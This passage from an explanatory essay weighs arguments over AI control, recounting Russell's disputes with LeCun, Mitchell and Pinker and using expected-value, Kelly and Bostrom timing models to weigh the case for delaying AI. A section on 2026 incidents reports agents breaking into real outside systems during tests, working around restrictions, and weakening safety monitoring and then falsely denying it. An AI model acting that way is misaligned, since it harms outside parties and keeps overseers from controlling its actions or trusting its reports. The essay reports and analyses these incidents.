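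In the written exchange, Russell first mentioned click-through as an example of the fixed objectives that engineers already build into machines. LeCun later used Facebook's experience with it to show how a company can change an objective when problems appear. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell then wrote that Facebook had stopped "because it was the wrong objective function". LeCun called the story "unremarkable" and compared it to early jetliners, which lost their wings until engineers fixed the problem.

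Russell's version leaves out the best part of LeCun's case. Russell is right that a sophisticated company did what LeCun said only a very stupid person would do, with a system that reached billions of people. But the company did, as LeCun says, notice and change course. LeCun also proposed as common ground that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so when harm appears. He thought this would be much easier with machines than with people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

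LeCun suggested that he and Russell disagreed about the chance of accidentally building a machine whose objective was both harmful and impossible to change. A machine that will achieve less of its present objective after an update has the same reason to avoid the update as the robot has to avoid being switched off. Facebook's algorithm could not resist correction because it had no information about Facebook's engineers. Russell also doubted that the correction had gone far enough, since the company was still maximising profit.

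Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, tried to mediate. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, and that Russell would not. He also worried that as machines and organisations grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react. This seems the most important objection to LeCun's approach. Learning from accidents works well in aviation because the harm from any one crash is limited, so people can study it afterwards.

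LeCun's last safeguard was a second AI built only to stop the first. He thought it would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. But the second AI would need a correct objective of its own, and nobody has shown that a specialist would win when its opponent can choose the kind of contest.

One of LeCun's arguments from 2019 is out of date. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had a plausible design for an autonomous system, the participants in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own. LeCun still thinks good design will solve the control problem. In August 2025, he wrote on LinkedIn that developers should hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy.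 Like Russell, he wants control to come from the way engineers build the machine. But Russell would ask how anyone can write the guardrails down correctly. He prefers machines that remain uncertain about what people want because of this difficulty.

### Common sense

Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level by getting rid of all the people. Some academic critics of *Human Compatible* doubted that a machine could be so capable and so obtuse at the same time. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2019) says that human reasoning is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she expects the same of any generally intelligent machine. She thinks the machine's objectives would develop as it lived among people, tempered by common sense and social judgement, and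 that nobody would "insert" them.

Mitchell also doubts that such a machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. She cites Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons calculate very fast, but people can't use that speed to add up a grocery bill.

Language models have turned out partly as Mitchell expected. They picked up a good deal of common sense from human writing, and today's chatbots don't need to be told not to solve climate change by killing everyone. Hofstadter's limit matters less than it seemed, because a model that is poor at mental arithmetic can write a program to do the sum. Mitchell thought general intelligence was many decades away, if not centuries, which now looks much too long.

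Russell's *Spectrum* article answers a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell says the program might understand the trouble very well and carry on, because the trouble doesn't count against its objective. A self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. This shows that a system can be very capable without having good values. Showing that this is possible doesn't refute Mitchell, who claims that it won't happen in practice, though she admits that she can't prove it.

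The ethicist David Leslie reviewed the book for *Nature* in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019). He saw no intelligence in Russell's domestic robot that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. In the extracts on Book Marks, he also raises a version of the benefits objection, saying that Russell fails to do justice to what AI already does for disease detection and disaster relief. Leslie thinks the real control problem is "reining in the triumphalist creators" of AI, which gives little reason to think that control will come by itself. Russell has moved some way towards Leslie's view and now blames the race between companies for much of the danger.

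### The 2026 incidents

By late 2026, the debate could draw on real incidents as well as hypothetical ones such as the coffee robot and the roasted cat. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In October it reported other unintended actions on real websites, where the models had mostly worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents.

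These incidents challenge all the critics' arguments. The models were not alive and had no evolved urge to dominate, yet they pursued tasks in ways nobody wanted. Their makers were not fools and had not forgotten about safety. Pinker's advice is to test a system before giving it control over anything, but in Anthropic's four cases the tests themselves caused the damage. Common sense didn't prevent it either, since a model that can discuss the ethics of hacking at length can still break into somebody's computer. Breaking into other computers is one of the behaviors for which Russell wanted a kill switch in 2023.

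LeCun could reply that engineers found the problems and acted on them. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But this process was sometimes slow. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were carrying out tasks that people had given them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. We also can't work out a failure rate from a list of failures without knowing how many tasks went well. Better training may remove the recklessness, as Pinker and LeCun would expect, or it may become more dangerous as the models become more capable.

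Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closest to Russell's fear. ABC News reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

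## How should benefits, risk and delay be weighed?

Even if Russell is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent machine, and that people would lose the benefits of AI if they lost control of it, it doesn't follow that they should wait until someone solves the problem. Safety work can take years, during which people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. Russell's reply to the benefits objection doesn't address this version of it, because someone can agree with him about the danger and still think that waiting would do too much harm.

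### The cost of waiting

Andreessen makes the case for speed in harsh terms. In his June 2023 essay for a16z, he calls the development of AI a "moral obligation". In his manifesto that October, he adds that any slowdown "will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. In response to the suspicion that only the owners of AI would gain, he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest.

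A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The first question was fair in 2023, but the general slowdown Russell now wants would probably hold back some medical research too. The second question is the better one. If failing to save people counts as killing them, then releasing a machine that kills them certainly does too, and the two death tolls have to be compared. About 62 million people die each year. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive means 82 million expected deaths. A one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be expected to save more lives than it lost, even if AI were going to abolish death on the day it arrived. Andreessen would reject this argument because he doesn't think the risk is real.

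Marc Andreessen wrote "Why AI will save the world" with politicians in mind. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" about AI had arrived in Washington, according to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023). Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that by October Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to him, and that he was about to appear at Schumer's forum on AI.

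The US government later made a similar argument. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean dismissing all safety concerns. This is close to what Russell calls deflection, because Vance acknowledged the concerns but moved on without saying how large he thought the risk was or how much a restriction might reduce it.

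### A worked example

Both of those quantities matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that AI under human control would be worth 100 and AI out of control would be worth nothing. Developers can release it now with a 10 per cent chance of losing control, or they can first do safety work that halves the chance to 5 per cent. The work delays the benefits, which costs *c*. Releasing now is worth 0.90 × 100 = 90 on average, so waiting is better if

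0.95 × (100 − *c*) > 90,

which means that *c* must be less than about 5.3.

This example assumes that failure only means people get nothing from AI. If failure also destroyed everything they already had, worth another 100, releasing now would be worth 0.90 × 200 = 180 and waiting would be worth 0.95 × (200 − *c*), so waiting would be better only if *c* were below about 10.5. If failure only meant getting nothing from AI, but safety work cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, *c* would have to be below about 0.05.

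These costs are easier to picture as delay. At the 5 per cent discount rate Russell used to estimate the benefits, a year's delay reduces their value by a little under 5 per cent.

| Risk now | Risk after safety work | What failure destroys | Highest acceptable cost, as a share of AI's benefits | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | AI's benefits | 5.3% | 13 months |
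| 10% | 5% | AI's benefits and an equal existing value | 10.5% | 27 months |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | AI's benefits | 0.05% | under 4 days |

More generally, let *B* be the benefits, *V* the existing value that failure would destroy, *p* the risk now and *q* the risk after the safety work. Waiting is better if

*c* < (*B* + *V*)(*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

Russell is right that larger benefits make safety more valuable. Taking five percentage points off the risk of losing his $13.5 quadrillion is worth about $675 trillion. But larger benefits also make waiting more expensive, and delaying the same sum by a year costs about $640 trillion. When *V* is zero, the two effects cancel, and the longest acceptable delay is 13 months whether AI is worth a billion dollars or a quadrillion. When *V* isn't zero, larger benefits shorten the acceptable delay, from 27 months towards 13. How long to wait therefore depends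 mostly on the size of the risk and how much of it the delay would remove, rather than on the size of the benefits.

Even a short delay isn't worthwhile if it doesn't reduce the risk. But some safety work needn't delay anything, because researchers can do it while other people build the system. The argument that delay postpones AI's benefits is no objection to that work.

### Killer gerbils

Pinker thinks the extinction scenarios belong in the bottom row of the table, if anywhere. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he says that people who study existential risk treat human extinction as an almost infinite harm, so that even a minute chance of it justifies any amount of effort. He objects that the same reasoning would require people to guard against every disaster that isn't logically impossible, such as the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death.

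He also fears that many clever people, who are in limited supply, will spend their careers on imaginary dangers when the world needs them to work on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease.

Russell asked whether Pinker would want a discussion first if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils. This is a good answer to Pinker's comparison, since many companies are trying to make superintelligence and nobody is breeding such gerbils. But the spending doesn't show that superintelligence would be dangerous. Pinker pointed out that the money wasn't going into machines with a single goal and the power to kidnap people.

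He is right that enormous harms can dominate a calculation. Suppose *V* includes everyone who might ever live and is therefore a thousand times as large as *B*. Cutting the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent would then be worth half of AI's benefits, and a still larger *V* would justify giving up all of them. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm, because if the chance of losing control is anywhere near 10 per cent, the people alive today are reason enough to spend a year or two on safety. Russell and Pinker mainly disagree about the probability, and Pinker never gave a figure for it.

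Pinker's worry about talent also depends on the probability. His worry is probably weaker than he suggests, since many people who work on AI safety would otherwise work on AI, not on Alzheimer's disease.

### Betting everything

Scott Alexander supports nuclear power and thinks that most new technologies have been excellent bets, but he is afraid of AI. In 2023 he explained the difference with the Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet that one can make again and again. If the chance of winning is *p* and each unit staked wins *b* units, the share to stake is

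*p* − (1 − *p*) ÷ *b*.

With a 75 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 25 per cent chance of losing it, that comes to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, or half of one's money.

A gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row has a 5.6 per cent chance of ending up with 1,024 times the starting sum, and otherwise loses everything. The average outcome, about 58 times the starting sum, is therefore misleading. Someone who stakes half their money each time can expect it to grow by about 14 per cent a round over a long run, and always has something left for the next bet.

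Alexander thinks of new technologies as a series of bets like these. A society that has a bad reactor accident loses part of its stake but can still make other bets. A technology that might destroy the world puts the whole stake at risk, so favourable odds aren't enough to justify the bet. So someone can think that the opponents of nuclear power did great harm and still want to hold back AI.

The analogy has some weaknesses. Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule maximise the average logarithm of their money, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Anyone who applied the rule strictly to human survival could therefore never accept any risk of extinction, however small, in return for any benefit. Pinker complains about this kind of reasoning. AI also arrives as a series of models, most of which are small bets. A company can release one, watch what goes wrong and fix it, as LeCun recommends.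 Alexander's argument applies only to a system so capable that its failure could be final, and developers may not know in advance which system that is.

### Money or years of life

The Stanford economist Charles Jones also uses logarithms but reaches a much bolder conclusion. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a constant yearly chance of human extinction, and asks how long people should keep using it.

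Jones gets the cost of the risk from what people will pay for their own safety. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. It makes sense to go on using AI as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < yearly growth.

With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the left side is 6 per cent and the right side is 10 per cent, so people should go on. As they get richer, they value a year of life more highly, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold. The cumulative chance of extinction by then is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the left side is 12 per cent from the outset, so they should never start.

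Under log utility, Jones's society is willing to take risks while the Kelly gambler is cautious, because Jones counts death as zero rather than minus infinity. He also finds that the result changes sharply if the benefit of extra money shrinks faster than log utility implies. In his next case, people stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. Well-being is then 6 for an average American today, 6.9 for someone with ten times the income, and never above 7. On this scale, Russell's almost tenfold rise in world income is a weaker reason to gamble, at least for people who are already comfortable. Poorer people have more to gain, and Jones expects them to be more willing to take the risk.

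He then considers a one-time risk of extinction from adopting AI. In the case just described, AI is worth adopting if that risk is below 4.9 per cent. Even if AI brought infinite wealth at once, the limit would only be 7.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and years of life are also what people would lose through extinction. The better medicine that Zuckerberg talked about is therefore a stronger reason to take risks than the prosperity in Russell's estimate.

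Jones leaves safety work and delay out of his model, though he says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to allow for a pause, and a corrected calculation from August 2025 shows that pausing is sometimes the best choice. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists another of his papers, on how much to spend on reducing the risk. His 2023 figures already suggest that it is worth spending a lot. In them, an American life is worth around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, about what the United States produces per head in a year.

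### Surgery or Russian roulette

Russell has compared the race to build AI to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites him and says the comparison is wrong because a person who declines to play Russian roulette stays safe, but about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

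He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a chance *x* of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97 per cent would be acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

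This compares launching now with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. Bostrom therefore works out how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk. He turns the 40 years into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk of launching is 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth every year. The first year's research lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points, which is close to the chance of dying during that year's wait. Bostrom's best plan is to wait eight months and launch when the risk is about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, his best plan is to wait more than nine years, until it has fallen to the same 19 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, it is better to wait until the risk is about 3 per cent.

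The calculation probably overstates the harm of short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the rate Bostrom uses. Putting the real rate into his equation, with nothing else changed, makes it best to wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. The figure should be somewhat higher, because the people alive today will die faster as they age. But starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the wait would be years, not eight months. The answer also depends on how much people care about the distant future. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and research that removes only a hundredth of it each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives immediate launch as the best choice, but a 29-year wait if people discount the future at 3 per cent a year.

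Bostrom wants developers to build a superintelligent system quickly and then pause before they deploy it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that researchers will learn most when they have the real system to study. In one of his scenarios, the best pause is about four months if the risk is 5 per cent and 16 months if it is 20 per cent. But if Russell is right about loss of control, a finished superintelligence may already be dangerous in the laboratory.

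Bostrom also describes how a badly run pause could make things worse. Governments might exempt their armed forces, or the work might move to less careful countries. Computing power could build up during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He considers a pause by the leading company the least troublesome kind, but notes that the leader is only a few months ahead.

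The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, an age at which Bostrom's patient might well choose the operation, but he is afraid that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. The label still has some basis, because in many of his scenarios the best plan is to launch sooner than developers otherwise would.

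### Who counts

Bostrom's patient will die soon without the operation. The same is true of every person alive, but not of humanity, which can go on for as long as people have children. His 2026 paper explicitly counts only the interests of people who already exist. Including people who might be born later changes the answer a great deal.

Bostrom had included them in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", where he estimated that if people could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would mean the loss of at least a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction mattered more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would waste all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, and he concluded that lowering the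 risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He added that people who care only about those already alive should accept a modified version of this conclusion.

In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, people should take less risk the more weight they give to the future, and in the limit none. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can make it worth accepting a risk of over 90 per cent, because all later generations live longer too. Jones gets this second result by comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people can wait and adopt it once it is safer, later generations will still live longer, and the people who lose by waiting are those who die in the meantime.

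Even people alive now don't all have the same interest in waiting. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while a healthy young person loses less by waiting for better odds. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since some of the old would wait for their grandchildren's sake and some of the young would hurry for their grandparents' sake.

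Russell wants companies to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, and he sets no time limit. If the proofs took five years, the delay would be a small loss on most of these calculations, provided the risk is as serious as he thinks. If they took fifty, someone who counts future generations could still accept the delay, but most people alive today would die before it ended.
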